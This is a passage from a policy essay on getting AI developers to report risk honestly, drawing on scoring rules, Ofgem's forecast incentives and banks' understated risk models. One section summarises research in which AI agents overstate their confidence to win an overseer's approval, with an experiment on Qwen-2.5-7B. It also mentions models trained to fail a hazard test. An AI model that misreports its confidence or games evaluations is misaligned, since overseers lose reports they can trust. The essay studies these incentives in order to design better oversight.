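Regulators would get their estimate of a delay's cost mainly from the developer, which would now have a reason to exaggerate it. They can check a claim about lost sales more easily than a claim about a future model's abilities, but much of the loss may be the value of beating a rival to market, which does not appear in the accounts. Full compensation would also remove one reason to make a model safer, since the developer would lose nothing when the regulator delayed a dangerous one.

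### Responding by degrees

Much of the trouble comes from the cliff at 20 percent, where one point makes a $500 million difference. Suppose the regulator's demands rise steadily instead, with more testing, more security and a slower rollout for each additional point of reported risk. If each percentage point costs the developer $25 million, the cost rises at a rate *c* of $2.5 billion per unit of probability. The developer then chooses *r* to minimize

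*k*(*r* − *p*)² + *cr*.

The minimum is where 2*k*(*r* − *p*) + *c* = 0, so the developer's best report is *r* = *p* − *c*/(2*k*). With *k* at $25 billion, every developer understates by 5 points. A developer that believes 30 percent reports 25 percent, and one that believes 12 percent reports 7 percent. A regulator that knows *c* and *k* can add the 5 points back.

In the cheap-talk example, the developer understated more when the regulator tried to correct for understatement. That doesn't happen here, because adding 5 points to every report raises the developer's costs by a fixed amount. It doesn't change what the developer saves by lowering its report another point, or the extra fine it risks by doing so.

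The correction fails near zero. Any developer that believes the risk is below 5 percent reports zero, so the regulator can't tell a 4 percent risk of catastrophe from a one-in-a-million risk, which is a serious gap. The logarithmic score largely closes it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that under that score the misreport is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it shrinks as the probability approaches zero. If *c* is a tenth of *k*, a developer that believes 1 percent reports about 0.91 percent under the logarithmic score, and one that believes 30 percent reports about 28. Under the Brier score with the same ratio, the first would report zero and the second 25 percent.

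A regulator can only correct for understatement if it knows how much each developer loses per point of reported risk. A company that loses $50 million per point rather than $25 million will understate by 10 points instead of 5. If it believes the risk is 30 percent, it will report 20, and a regulator that adds back 5 will arrive at 25. Also, if the right policy is to stop every model above 20 percent and leave the others alone, a gradual response will burden some safe models and be too lenient with some dangerous ones.

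Boutilier considered keeping the threshold secret, which has a similar effect to a sliding scale. Suppose developers think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 40 percent. Each point they take off their forecast then lowers the chance of a delay by one in thirty, which is worth about $17 million to a company that would lose $500 million from a delay. With *k* at $25 billion, the developer at 30 percent understates by about 3 points, whereas a known threshold of 20 percent would have led it to forecast below 20. Secrecy reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. It is also legally awkward, since companies generally expect to know which rules apply to them. And after a few decisions, developers would learn roughly where the threshold was.

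### The credibility trilemma

Lovén and colleagues were mainly interested in AI agents that need permission to act. In their model, an agent chooses an action and states how confident it is of success, and an overseer approves the action if the stated confidence is high enough. The agent's reward depends on how accurate its stated confidence is and, if the action is approved, on the value of the task. The "trilemma" is that such an agent can't always choose the most useful action, state its true confidence and get approval all at the same time.

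Suppose an overseer approves only actions with at least an 80 percent chance of success, and an agent's most useful action has a 60 percent chance. If the agent reports this honestly, the overseer will reject the action. To get approval, the agent must exaggerate the chance of success or propose a safer, less useful action. Similarly, a developer whose most useful model is above a risk threshold can accept regulation, understate the risk, or build a less capable model.

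Stated this way, the result is less alarming than its name suggests, since a threshold is useful only if it sometimes stops someone. It also rests on assumptions that only partly fit developers. It assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success and the overseer does not, and that the overseer announces a rule in advance and keeps to it. It also assumes that the agent must take part, and that each decision stands alone, so the agent has no reputation to lose. Real developers are unsure of their own risks, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning, but they also deal with the same regulator year after year.

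The accompanying experiment tested a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. For each task, the researchers generated several answers and calculated a confidence figure for each from the model's word probabilities. A program then selected the answer with the highest combined reward for accuracy and for clearing the approval threshold. On tasks the model was bad at, the selected confidence figures clustered just above the threshold. Without the reward for approval, selection improved calibration. These results confirm that the arithmetic of the incentive holds in a real system, but they are not evidence of how a company would behave, because the program was built to maximize the reward.

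The paper's more useful finding for a regulator is that an overseer can sometimes move the threshold to allow for the lies it expects. In the developer example with *k* at $50 billion, the regulator would announce a delay for anyone who reports 10 percent or more. A developer that believes 20 percent would have to understate by 10 points to avoid the delay, which costs exactly the $500 million it would save. Developers above 20 percent therefore report honestly and accept the delay, while those between 10 and 20 understate and avoid it, so the regulator delays exactly the models it wanted to delay.

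But a developer that believes the probability is 15 percent and honestly reports it faces a delay the regulator never intended. The method also requires large fines and the same amount at stake for every developer. If *k* is below $12.5 billion, the adjusted threshold would have to be negative.

Lovén and colleagues describe two solutions. An authority can force the agent to follow an honest reporting policy, or a separate party that sees the same evidence but gains nothing from approval can report instead. For a developer, that party would be a forecaster with inside access and no stake in the release.

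### Forecasts about releases that never happen

The hacking test in these examples resolves whether or not the regulator delays the release. But a forecast of the harm from releasing a model is conditional on the release, so nobody can score it if the regulator blocks the release. Boutilier's compensation does not solve this, because he assumes that the outcome is independent of the decision, as the weather is independent of where the mayor holds the ceremony.

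When the regulator scores forecasts only for models it allows to be released, developers may misreport in either direction. Suppose *k* is $1 billion and a block costs the developer $500 million. A developer that puts the risk at 30 percent but reports just under the 20 percent threshold expects a fine of about $220 million. That is less than the cost of a block, so it understates the risk. Now suppose *k* is $10 billion. A developer that puts the risk at 10 percent expects a fine of $900 million if it reports honestly and releases the model. It would do better to claim 20 percent, accept the $500 million block and avoid having its forecast scored.

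*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert who doesn't care about the decision can still expect to gain by lying. A company is choosing between investments in solar and wind power, and it pays experts for improving on the current forecast. That forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is really one-third. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, nobody tests the solar forecast, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn money for having corrected the solar forecast.

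In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best cannot guarantee honest forecasts about every option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) argues that using several forecasters can overcome this limitation. Chen and colleagues found that a decision maker with a single forecaster has to choose at random, giving every option some chance, to guarantee honest forecasts.

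A regulator could, for instance, block 95 percent of the models with forecasts over 20 percent, release the other 5 percent by lottery, and multiply the developer's fine by 20 for any model released this way. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the developer would face the same expected fine as if every forecast resolved, and it could no longer gain by steering the regulator towards the option it wanted scored.

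A regulator using the lottery must sometimes do what it believes to be wrong. If 100 models each had a 30 percent chance of causing serious harm, the lottery would release five of them and cause one or two such harms on average. No government would accept that if the harm were an epidemic. A one-in-a-million lottery would be safer, but the regulator would have to multiply the fine by a million, and no company could pay it. Developers would also have to believe that the regulator would go through with releasing a model if the lottery selected it.

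Lotteries are easier to defend when the stakes are small and reversible. A regulator could randomly choose which low-risk models get an extra month of testing, and compare the results with the forecasts. For severe risks, the regulator does better to ask developers to forecast something that will happen whether or not it restricts the model, such as the result of a test in a sealed laboratory. The value of that forecast depends on how much the test reveals about the harm.

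Chen and colleagues also describe a method without a lottery. The decision maker asks the expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast, and rewards the expert according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. But the method assumes that the expert has no preference between the options. A developer with $500 million at stake in the decision would have to bear enough of the eventual harm to outweigh that interest, and for a catastrophe that may be more than it owns.

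### A menu for British energy networks

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed a different approach to regulating companies that know more than their regulator. The regulator offers a menu of contracts and lets each company choose one. If the menu is well designed, companies with different private information choose different contracts, so the regulator can infer that information from their choices.

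Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity networks in Great Britain, used such a menu, called the Information Quality Incentive. Network companies are local monopolies, and Ofgem decides years in advance how much each may recover from customers, relying partly on the companies' own spending forecasts. A company keeps part of any allowance it doesn't use, so it has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

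The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, explains how the scheme worked for electricity distribution. A higher forecast had three effects:

- It raised the company's allowance, which was three-quarters of Ofgem's own estimate plus a quarter of the company's forecast.
- It lowered the share of any underspending that the company could keep, and the share of any overspending that it had to bear.
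- It reduced an upfront reward, which turned into a penalty for high forecasts.

A company might privately expect to spend £100 million, the same amount Ofgem thinks it should spend. If it forecasts £120 million, its allowance is £105 million. It then underspends by £5 million and keeps half, or £2.5 million, but pays an upfront penalty of £1.8 million, so it gains £0.7 million. If it forecasts £100 million, it doesn't underspend, but it receives an upfront reward of £1.7 million, which is £1 million more than it would gain by inflating its forecast.

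The table shows some results from Ofgem's matrix, in millions of pounds, for a company with an Ofgem estimate of £100 million.

| Actual spending | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | **8.0** | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** |

The best figure in each row is where the forecast equals the spending. A company that expects to spend £120 million will lose money whatever it forecasts, but it loses least by forecasting £120 million, because a high forecast protects it from bearing most of the overspending. Within any column, the company does better the less it spends. Ofgem therefore rewarded honest forecasts without removing the incentive to cut costs.

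### Why Ofgem replaced it

Companies still forecast too high. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) compared companies' original forecasts with what they then expected to spend by the end of the price controls, which were more than half over in three of the four sectors. The forecasts were higher by about 22 percent in gas distribution, 20 percent in electricity transmission, 10 percent in electricity distribution and 3 percent in gas transmission. Ofgem (2018) concluded that the scheme had "not been fully effective". Companies had overestimated their spending in one price control after another, even though accurate forecasts would have earned them more.

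Ofgem accepted that some of the gap could be genuine savings that companies found later, so the gap does not prove that they lied. Nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the scheme and argued that particular circumstances explained the gap. If a developer forecast ten security incidents and had four, an AI regulator would have the same difficulty telling whether the developer had exaggerated or had improved its security.

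One likely weakness was the small reward for accuracy. In the table, a company that expects to spend £100 million loses only £0.2 million by forecasting £110 million. In Ofgem's example from gas distribution, a company forecast £105 million, spent £85 million and lost just £0.3 million of a possible £12.4 million. As with the Brier score, small departures from an honest forecast barely change the payoff in the matrix.

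Companies also had a reason to exaggerate, because Ofgem used their forecasts to help set its own estimates. Under the matrix above, an honest forecast earns a company the most only if Ofgem's estimate stays fixed. Suppose a company expects to spend £100 million but forecasts £110 million, and this raises Ofgem's estimate from £100 million to £101 million. That increase is worth about £0.6 million to the company, or three times what the exaggeration cost. Ofgem wanted any new version of the scheme to be less sensitive to companies' influence.

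Ofgem also changed the rewards after the electricity distribution companies had submitted their plans. It had promised that a company whose forecast matched Ofgem's estimate would break even. It then cut its estimates further, which left every company group 4 to 13 percent above them in the final figures. No company would have earned a reward, so Ofgem moved the break-even point to 2.9 percent above its estimate. By its own account, this reduced the companies' penalties by about £290 million at customers' expense. British Gas, which pays the networks to deliver its energy, appealed, arguing that the change could not improve forecasts already made and would teach companies to expect leniency next time. The Competition and Markets Authority partly agreed and cut the networks' revenue by around £105 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, an account of the case by the economic consultancy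 Oxera.

For the price controls that began in 2021, Ofgem dropped the matrix. It judged business plans directly, rewarding good ones and penalizing poor ones, and let companies keep a larger share of their savings where it was confident of its own cost estimates. Oxera (2020) described the same two tools in the plans for electricity distribution. Ofgem had illustrated the savings rule in 2018 with a company for which it could independently estimate 60 percent of the budget. The company would keep half of any savings on that part and none on the rest, or 30 percent overall. A company therefore gains little by inflating a forecast that Ofgem can't check.

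In its *RIIO-2 Network Price Controls Draft Impact Assessment* (2019), Ofgem estimated that the new sharing rates and information tools would benefit customers by £225 million over five years, with a range from a loss of £676 million to a gain of £1,032 million. Companies still ask for much more than Ofgem thinks they need. In its decisions for the next round of price controls, Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending they requested, compared with 84 percent in the round before (Oxera, 2025). These percentages are only indirect evidence about honesty, because they compare requests with allowances rather than with what the companies went on to spend.

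### What a menu for AI developers would need

A regulator might offer a developer a menu of three licences for its next model. Suppose a full delay would cost the developer $500 million and a short one $250 million. The developer pays any fine its licence carries if the model passes an outside laboratory's hacking test.

| Licence | Cost of delay | Fine if the model passes | Best for a developer that believes |
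|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | None | $3.5 billion | Under 10 percent |
| Short delay | $250 million | $1 billion | 10 to 25 percent |
| Full delay | $500 million | None | Over 25 percent |

A developer that puts the probability at 15 percent would expect to lose $525 million with immediate release, $400 million with the short delay and $500 million with the full delay, so it chooses the short delay. The regulator can infer the approximate probability from that choice without asking for it, and could estimate it more precisely by offering more licences.

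Such a menu needs an outcome that someone can measure and that the developer can't fake. For Ofgem, that outcome was the network companies' spending, which they reported in pounds every year. A company usually improved its result by spending less, which was what Ofgem wanted. An AI developer could improve its result by making the model less dangerous or by training it to fail the test, and the regulator would have to be able to tell which it had done.

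The definition of failure also matters. Singh and colleagues analyse menus of licences whose value depends on test results. The menus are designed so that companies that break the rules can't expect to recover their entry fee from any licence. They prove that such a menu can perfectly separate compliant from non-compliant companies only if every random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. Checklists often break this condition. Suppose a model must give dangerous answers to fewer than 10 percent of questions in both biology and hacking. One model gives them to 18 percent of the biology questions and none of the hacking questions, and a second model does the reverse. Both models fail, but a company that sends each question to one of them at random will average 9 percent on both tests and pass.

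The regulator also needs to give developers an incentive to forecast honestly. Ofgem decides what network companies may charge, so it could reward a good forecast with customers' money. An AI regulator doesn't control developers' income in this way. It could offer a faster review, fewer inspections or government contracts, but rewarding a good forecast with a faster review means giving the developer less scrutiny. The regulator could also use fines, but most existing ones are too small. At a 20 percent threshold, New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would keep a developer honest only if the delay cost it less than $200,000.

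## What happened when banks reported their own risk

Bank regulators have scored banks' forecasts of their own risk since the late 1990s, probably the longest trial of the idea in any industry. A bank has to fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. Riskier banks need more capital, which is expensive, so a bank saves money by reporting low risk. In 1993 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and regulators, proposed a standard formula for the risk of trading losses. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The committee agreed in 1996 but had regulators check the models against actual trading results.

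### Value at risk and the backtest

Under the 1996 rules, a bank reported its value at risk. A one-day, 99 percent value at risk of $100 million is a forecast that the bank will lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 100. To set the bank's capital, regulators converted this to a ten-day loss, usually by multiplying it by the square root of 10, and then multiplied that by at least 3. With a multiplier of 3, this bank would need about $950 million of capital, or about $760 million if it reported $80 million instead.

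The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes how regulators check these reports. A backtest compares earlier risk estimates with the losses that followed. Every quarter, the regulator counts how many of the past 250 trading days were exceptions, days when the bank lost more than its value at risk. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. A bank with more than four needs a higher multiplier.

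| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% |

The current multipliers look much lower, but they apply to a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. In both versions, a bank in the red zone needs a third more capital than one in the green zone.

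An honest bank with an accurate model will fall outside the green zone about 11 percent of the time. A model that covers only 98 percent of days, and so has twice as many exceptions as it should, will still land in the green zone 44 percent of the time. The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off could keep both kinds of error rare. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound or accept the higher multiplier. In the red zone, the multiplier goes up almost automatically.

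These penalties are mild. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million, but it reports $81 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about 7.5 exceptions a year. Seven exceptions raise its multiplier to 3.65. Before the ten-day conversion, its requirement is then 3.65 × $81 million, or $296 million, compared with 3 × $100 million, or $300 million, for an honest bank. Even after the regulator catches it, the bank needs no more capital than an honest one, and it has already had a year of lower requirements. The Committee intended the increase to bring a faulty model up to the 99 percent standard, not to punish the bank. A bank that reported only $50 million would be well into the red zone, but the multiplier stops at 4, so it would still need a third less capital than an honest bank. To deter such underreporting, regulators rely on closer supervision and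 their power to forbid the model.

The current rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, also close some loopholes. If a bank can't produce its estimate or its result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing data. Regulators compare each estimate with the bank's actual result and with the result it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. They use whichever comparison gives more exceptions, so a bank can't hide a bad estimate with profitable trading later in the day.

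### Banks that were short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the reported risks and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Accurate models would have produced 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks came close to that over the whole period, averaging 0.54, but their average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. They seem to have overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed to know it.

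To test whether the crisis had simply surprised everyone, Begley and colleagues looked at which banks had the exceptions. Losses should exceed a 99 percent estimate on one day in 100 however much risk a bank takes, because a riskier bank should report a larger number. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in the same quarter. A bank that started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average. Begley and colleagues estimated that such a bank reported about 20 percent less risk than an honest bank would.

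The effect was stronger for banks with large trading businesses, after a fall in a bank's share price, and when the whole financial system was under stress. Understating risk lets a weak bank hold less capital when capital is hardest to raise. Any penalty comes later, when the bank may have recovered.

Weak banks might also have had worse models, which failed in the crisis without any intent to understate risk. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four or more exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to be in the yellow zone soon anyway, so it has less reason to avoid another. Banks with four to eight exceptions averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because a bank with a bad model would have many exceptions in both periods and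 because only 24 of the 445 observations were in the higher group. But low capital also had a larger effect in that group, which is harder to explain by bad models alone.

### German banks' loans

Loan estimates take longer to check than trading estimates. In 2007 Germany began to let banks set their capital for loans using their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it would fail to repay within a year. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks studied in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank could have some loans for which a low estimate reduced the capital it needed and others for which it did not.

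Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one under each set of rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default. On average, the estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank whose capital requirement depended on it. For a loan to a typical borrower, that cut the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a related pattern among banks that shared the same loans. Those with less capital tended to give lower risk estimates.

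Banks also underestimated defaults on loans under the new rules. They estimated an average default rate of 1.8 percent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent defaulted in each year from 2008 to 2012. For the other loans, they estimated 2.6 percent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates, their capital requirement for the loans under the new rules would have been €34.7 billion (76 percent) higher.

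Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent interest on the loans under the new rules and 7.9 percent on the others. They reported lower risk on the loans for which they charged more, which suggests that they knew those loans were risky.

Banks could have underestimated risk in this way without committing fraud. They did not noticeably lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a group of loans moved to the new rules, so an inspector looking for changed estimates might have found none. The underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

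### JPMorgan's new model

In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. It lost at least $6.2 billion on them that year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) used emails and recorded phone calls to reconstruct how the office had measured its risk.

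JPMorgan had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank needs. In December 2011 the manager who oversaw the traders proposed a $13 billion reduction. Of that, $7 billion would come from changing the risk models and only $2 billion from reducing the positions. An analyst who worked with the traders had been under pressure to finish a new value-at-risk model quickly, despite never having designed one before.

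On January 16, 2012, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million, and its trades pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. The traders did not cut their positions. On January 30 the office switched to the new model, and its reported risk appeared to halve, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank later discovered that it had not implemented the model properly and went back to the old one.

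The traders did have an argument for a new model. Losses should have exceeded the old model's estimate on about five days in 100, but the analyst told the subcommittee that this had not happened once in the previous year. The old model may well have overstated the risk of ordinary trading. But the December plan set out how much each change of model would save, which suggests that accuracy was not the main aim.

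Another of the bank's measures gave a better warning. In early March, staff outside the office calculated a figure of $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer took this to mean that the portfolio could lose about $6 billion in a year, and he told the manager that the numbers "look like garbage". The traders disputed the method and made very large trades later that month. The subcommittee recommended investigating models that substantially lower reported risk.

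### Stress tests, limits on models and the output floor

Since the financial crisis, regulators have relied less on banks' own estimates. In its regular stress tests, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. Large banks also run their own tests, but the Fed's results determine part of each bank's capital requirement, so a bank can't reduce that part by choosing a model that predicts smaller losses. The Fed still depends on banks for data about their loans, and an error in one of its models could skew its estimates for every bank at once.

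In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to ask for public comment on its stress test models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed said the changes would make the test more transparent and banks' capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). But averaging also delays the full effect of new losses on the results. If a bank's estimated losses rise from 3 to 5 percent of its assets, the two-year average rises only to 4 percent at first. Zhao (2023) argues that showing banks the regulator's models helps them understand their own assets, but also lets banks with bad assets adjust their reports to get a favourable result.

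Regulators have also restricted what banks may model. Under the current Basel rules, a trading desk whose daily losses exceed its 99 percent estimate more than 12 times in a year has to use the standard formula. In March 2026, US regulators proposed a single set of requirements for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, to replace approaches that rely on banks' own models (Orrick (2026)). According to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, banks could still use models for trading risk, but not for loans or operational failures. The Fed scheduled a vote on final capital rules for December 10, 2026 (Gayed (2026), *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

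International rules also include an output floor, which prevents a bank's models from reducing its capital requirement below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas gave $10 billion and the bank's models gave $6 billion, the bank would need $7.25 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk. But such a bank would need $7.25 billion whether its honest figure was $5 billion or $7 billion, so it would save nothing by becoming slightly safer. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes a floor at this level in a 2023 US proposal. The 2026 proposal would let large banks keep their models only for trading risk, and it rejects the floor there.

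### Why regulators allowed models at all

Standard formulas can also encourage banks to take risks. Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, a bank generally needed $8 million of capital for an unsecured $100 million loan to a company, whether the company was sound or struggling. The struggling company would pay more interest, so the formula gave banks a reason to prefer it. A bank's own model could distinguish the two. The formulas proposed in 2026 are more detailed. For example, they base the capital for a property loan partly on the loan's size relative to the property's value. But Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long-awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* says they are still less tailored than internal models.

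The German evidence also partly supports using models. Behn and colleagues found that the approved models were better than those awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. This is unsurprising, since supervisors held back the less advanced models, but it means that a model can rank risks well while underestimating all of them. A regulator could use such a model to decide which loans need the most capital, and use past default rates to decide how much the whole group needs.

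### What carries over to AI

A bank's trading estimates can be checked against results every day, so a regulator can often detect a large understatement within a year. Loan estimates take a year or more to check. Behn and colleagues had tens of thousands of loan estimates, but borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the study needed data from both a downturn and a recovery. There is no usable sample of AI catastrophes, so a regulator could test developers' forecasts against outcomes only for more frequent events.

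Even in banking, a good backtest shows little about rare disasters. Suppose a bank makes a small profit on most days but loses $5 billion on one day in 5,000, or about once in 20 years. A 99 percent loss estimate allows for larger losses on 50 of those 5,000 days, so the bank could pass every backtest until the $5 billion loss made it fail.

But some of the banking rules would work without a large sample. An AI regulator could count missing records against the developer, as the Basel rules do with banks. If a test without reliable logs counted as a containment failure, developers would have a strong reason to protect their logs from the kind of tampering seen in the Hugging Face attack.

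The regulator could also adapt the output floor. It would set standard safeguards using facts it can check, such as a model's score on an outside laboratory's test, and limit how far a developer's own risk assessment could reduce them. If the standard rule required 40 days of testing before release, a 72.5 percent floor would require at least 29 days, however reassuring the developer's assessment. The standard rule would be hard to choose because an AI regulator would have to guess how much danger a given test score implies, whereas bank regulators can base their rules on long records of defaults.

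JPMorgan's switch suggests that when a developer changes a threshold or the way it measures risk, the regulator could require results under both the old and new versions for a year. Anthropic made several such changes in 2026. Even if the new version is better, the regulator could then see how much of any fall in reported risk came from the change.

A regulator could also compare a developer's reports with its business decisions, as Behn and colleagues did with interest rates. If a developer says its next model is unlikely to be much better at hacking but is planning a far more expensive security system for it, the regulator should ask why. In the banking studies, banks understated their risk most when capital was scarce. This suggests that an AI regulator should be most suspicious of a reassuring report when a delay would hurt the developer most, for example when it is running out of money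 or a rival is about to release a better model.

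## Comparing forecasts across developers and with outside forecasters

A regulator that asks several developers the same question on the same day can learn from differences between their forecasts before any of them resolve. If four companies give an event about a 10 percent chance and a fifth gives it 50 percent, at least one company has misjudged the question, misreported its forecast, or seen evidence that others lack, and the regulator can start asking which of these happened.

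### Yardstick competition

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer considered a regulator that sets prices for local monopolies. If the regulator bases each company's price on that company's own costs, the company has little reason to cut them. Shleifer proposed basing the price on the average costs of similar companies elsewhere. A company then keeps whatever it saves, and it gains nothing by exaggerating its costs because they don't affect its price.

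A regulator could base each developer's testing requirements on other developers' forecasts. Suppose it asks four developers how likely it is that at least one company's model will pass a certain hacking test by the end of next year. It then uses the average answer of the other three to decide how much testing each developer must do, requiring more when the average is higher. A developer that understates the probability reduces the testing its rivals must do but not its own. British energy network companies, by contrast, had an incentive to inflate their forecasts, because a company's higher forecast could raise the regulator Ofgem's estimate of what that same company needed.

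The developer might now exaggerate the danger to burden its rivals. The method also works only for questions about the whole industry, because a developer's rivals know little about its next model.

Comparison can also separate bad luck from bad forecasting. Suppose four developers each forecast ten containment failures in a year, and then a flaw turns up in software they all use. Three of them have 18, 19 and 21 failures, and the other has 40. The shared flaw probably explains why all four exceeded ten, but the developer with 40 would still have to explain about twenty more. The regulator would first need to adjust for differences between the companies, for example by counting failures per million hours of agent work, so that the largest developer doesn't look like the worst forecaster just because its agents do more work.

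### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

Banking provides the strongest evidence that comparison can expose slanted estimates. Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. Each bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default, and the actual chance is the same for all of them.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), an earlier version of their study of shared loans, compares different banks' risk estimates for the same loan. US regulators collect data on syndicated loans of at least $20 million, and from 2010 to 2013 the largest banks had to report their own risk estimates every quarter. The data covered 15 banks, 14,870 loans and 7,569 borrowers, with an average of 2.4 banks reporting on each loan. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos took the median estimate and measured how far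 each bank's estimate was from it.

One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's averaged 69 percent above it. Banks whose ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower gave default probabilities that were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, on loans with a typical median estimate of 0.7 percent. When loans are weighted by size, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was about one percentage point, which can change the capital a bank needs for a typical loan by a third.

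Plosser and Santos tested innocent explanations for why banks with little capital gave lower risk estimates. A given bank's estimates also fell when its own capital ratio fell, which counts against the idea that these banks are simply more relaxed about risk. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for how many of the loans each bank had joined, in case low-capital banks joined only the loans they considered safe. The bias was larger where it saved more capital, on big loans and risky borrowers. It was also larger for private companies, about which outsiders have less information to contradict a bank. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that they knew things about borrowers that they left out of their reports.

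The study compared banks only with each other, so it would not have shown if all 15 had understated risk by the same amount. A disagreement over one loan also means little. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large US banks differed substantially on loans they shared, but that only a few were systematically high or low. To detect bias, a regulator has to check whether a developer's forecasts differ from others in the same direction across many questions. For comparison, half the banks in the 15-bank study reported on more than 561 loans each.

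An AI regulator would not need that many to catch a large slant. Suppose an honest developer's answers typically fall 10 percentage points above or below its peers' median, and a dishonest developer shades its answers down by 5 points on average. At the statistical standards used earlier for outcomes, the regulator needs roughly

[(1.645 + 0.84) × 10 ÷ 5]² ≈ 25

shared questions to detect the shading. It could ask all 25 on one morning, whereas it would need about 150 resolved events to distinguish a true 10 percent rate from a reported 5 percent. The 25 questions must be different enough that a developer's errors on them are independent. Ten questions about hacking might measure one opinion ten times.

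Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons could change what banks report. A bank might stop estimating the risk of a loan and start guessing what other banks will say. A developer with alarming private test results would face the same temptation if an unusual forecast triggered an inspection. A regulator can reduce this temptation by collecting sealed forecasts from all developers at the same time, and by responding to an outlier first with a conversation rather than a penalty.

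### Scoring answers without an outcome

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a scheme that pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so that nobody needs to learn the true answer.

Suppose two developers each study new hacking techniques and privately judge 20 percent of them dangerous. When one developer judges a technique dangerous, the other has a 40 percent chance of agreeing. When one judges a technique harmless, the other has a 15 percent chance of judging it dangerous. If the regulator paid developers for agreeing, a developer that judged a technique dangerous would do better to report it as harmless, because that report would match the other developer's judgment 60 percent of the time instead of 40.

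Under peer prediction, the regulator converts each developer's answer into a forecast of the other developer's answer. "Dangerous" becomes a 40 percent forecast that the other will say "dangerous", and "harmless" becomes a 15 percent forecast. The developer receives the Brier score of that forecast, where lower is better. As long as the other developer answers honestly, honesty gives the best expected score. For example, a developer that judges the technique dangerous expects to score 0.24 by saying so and 0.30 by saying "harmless".

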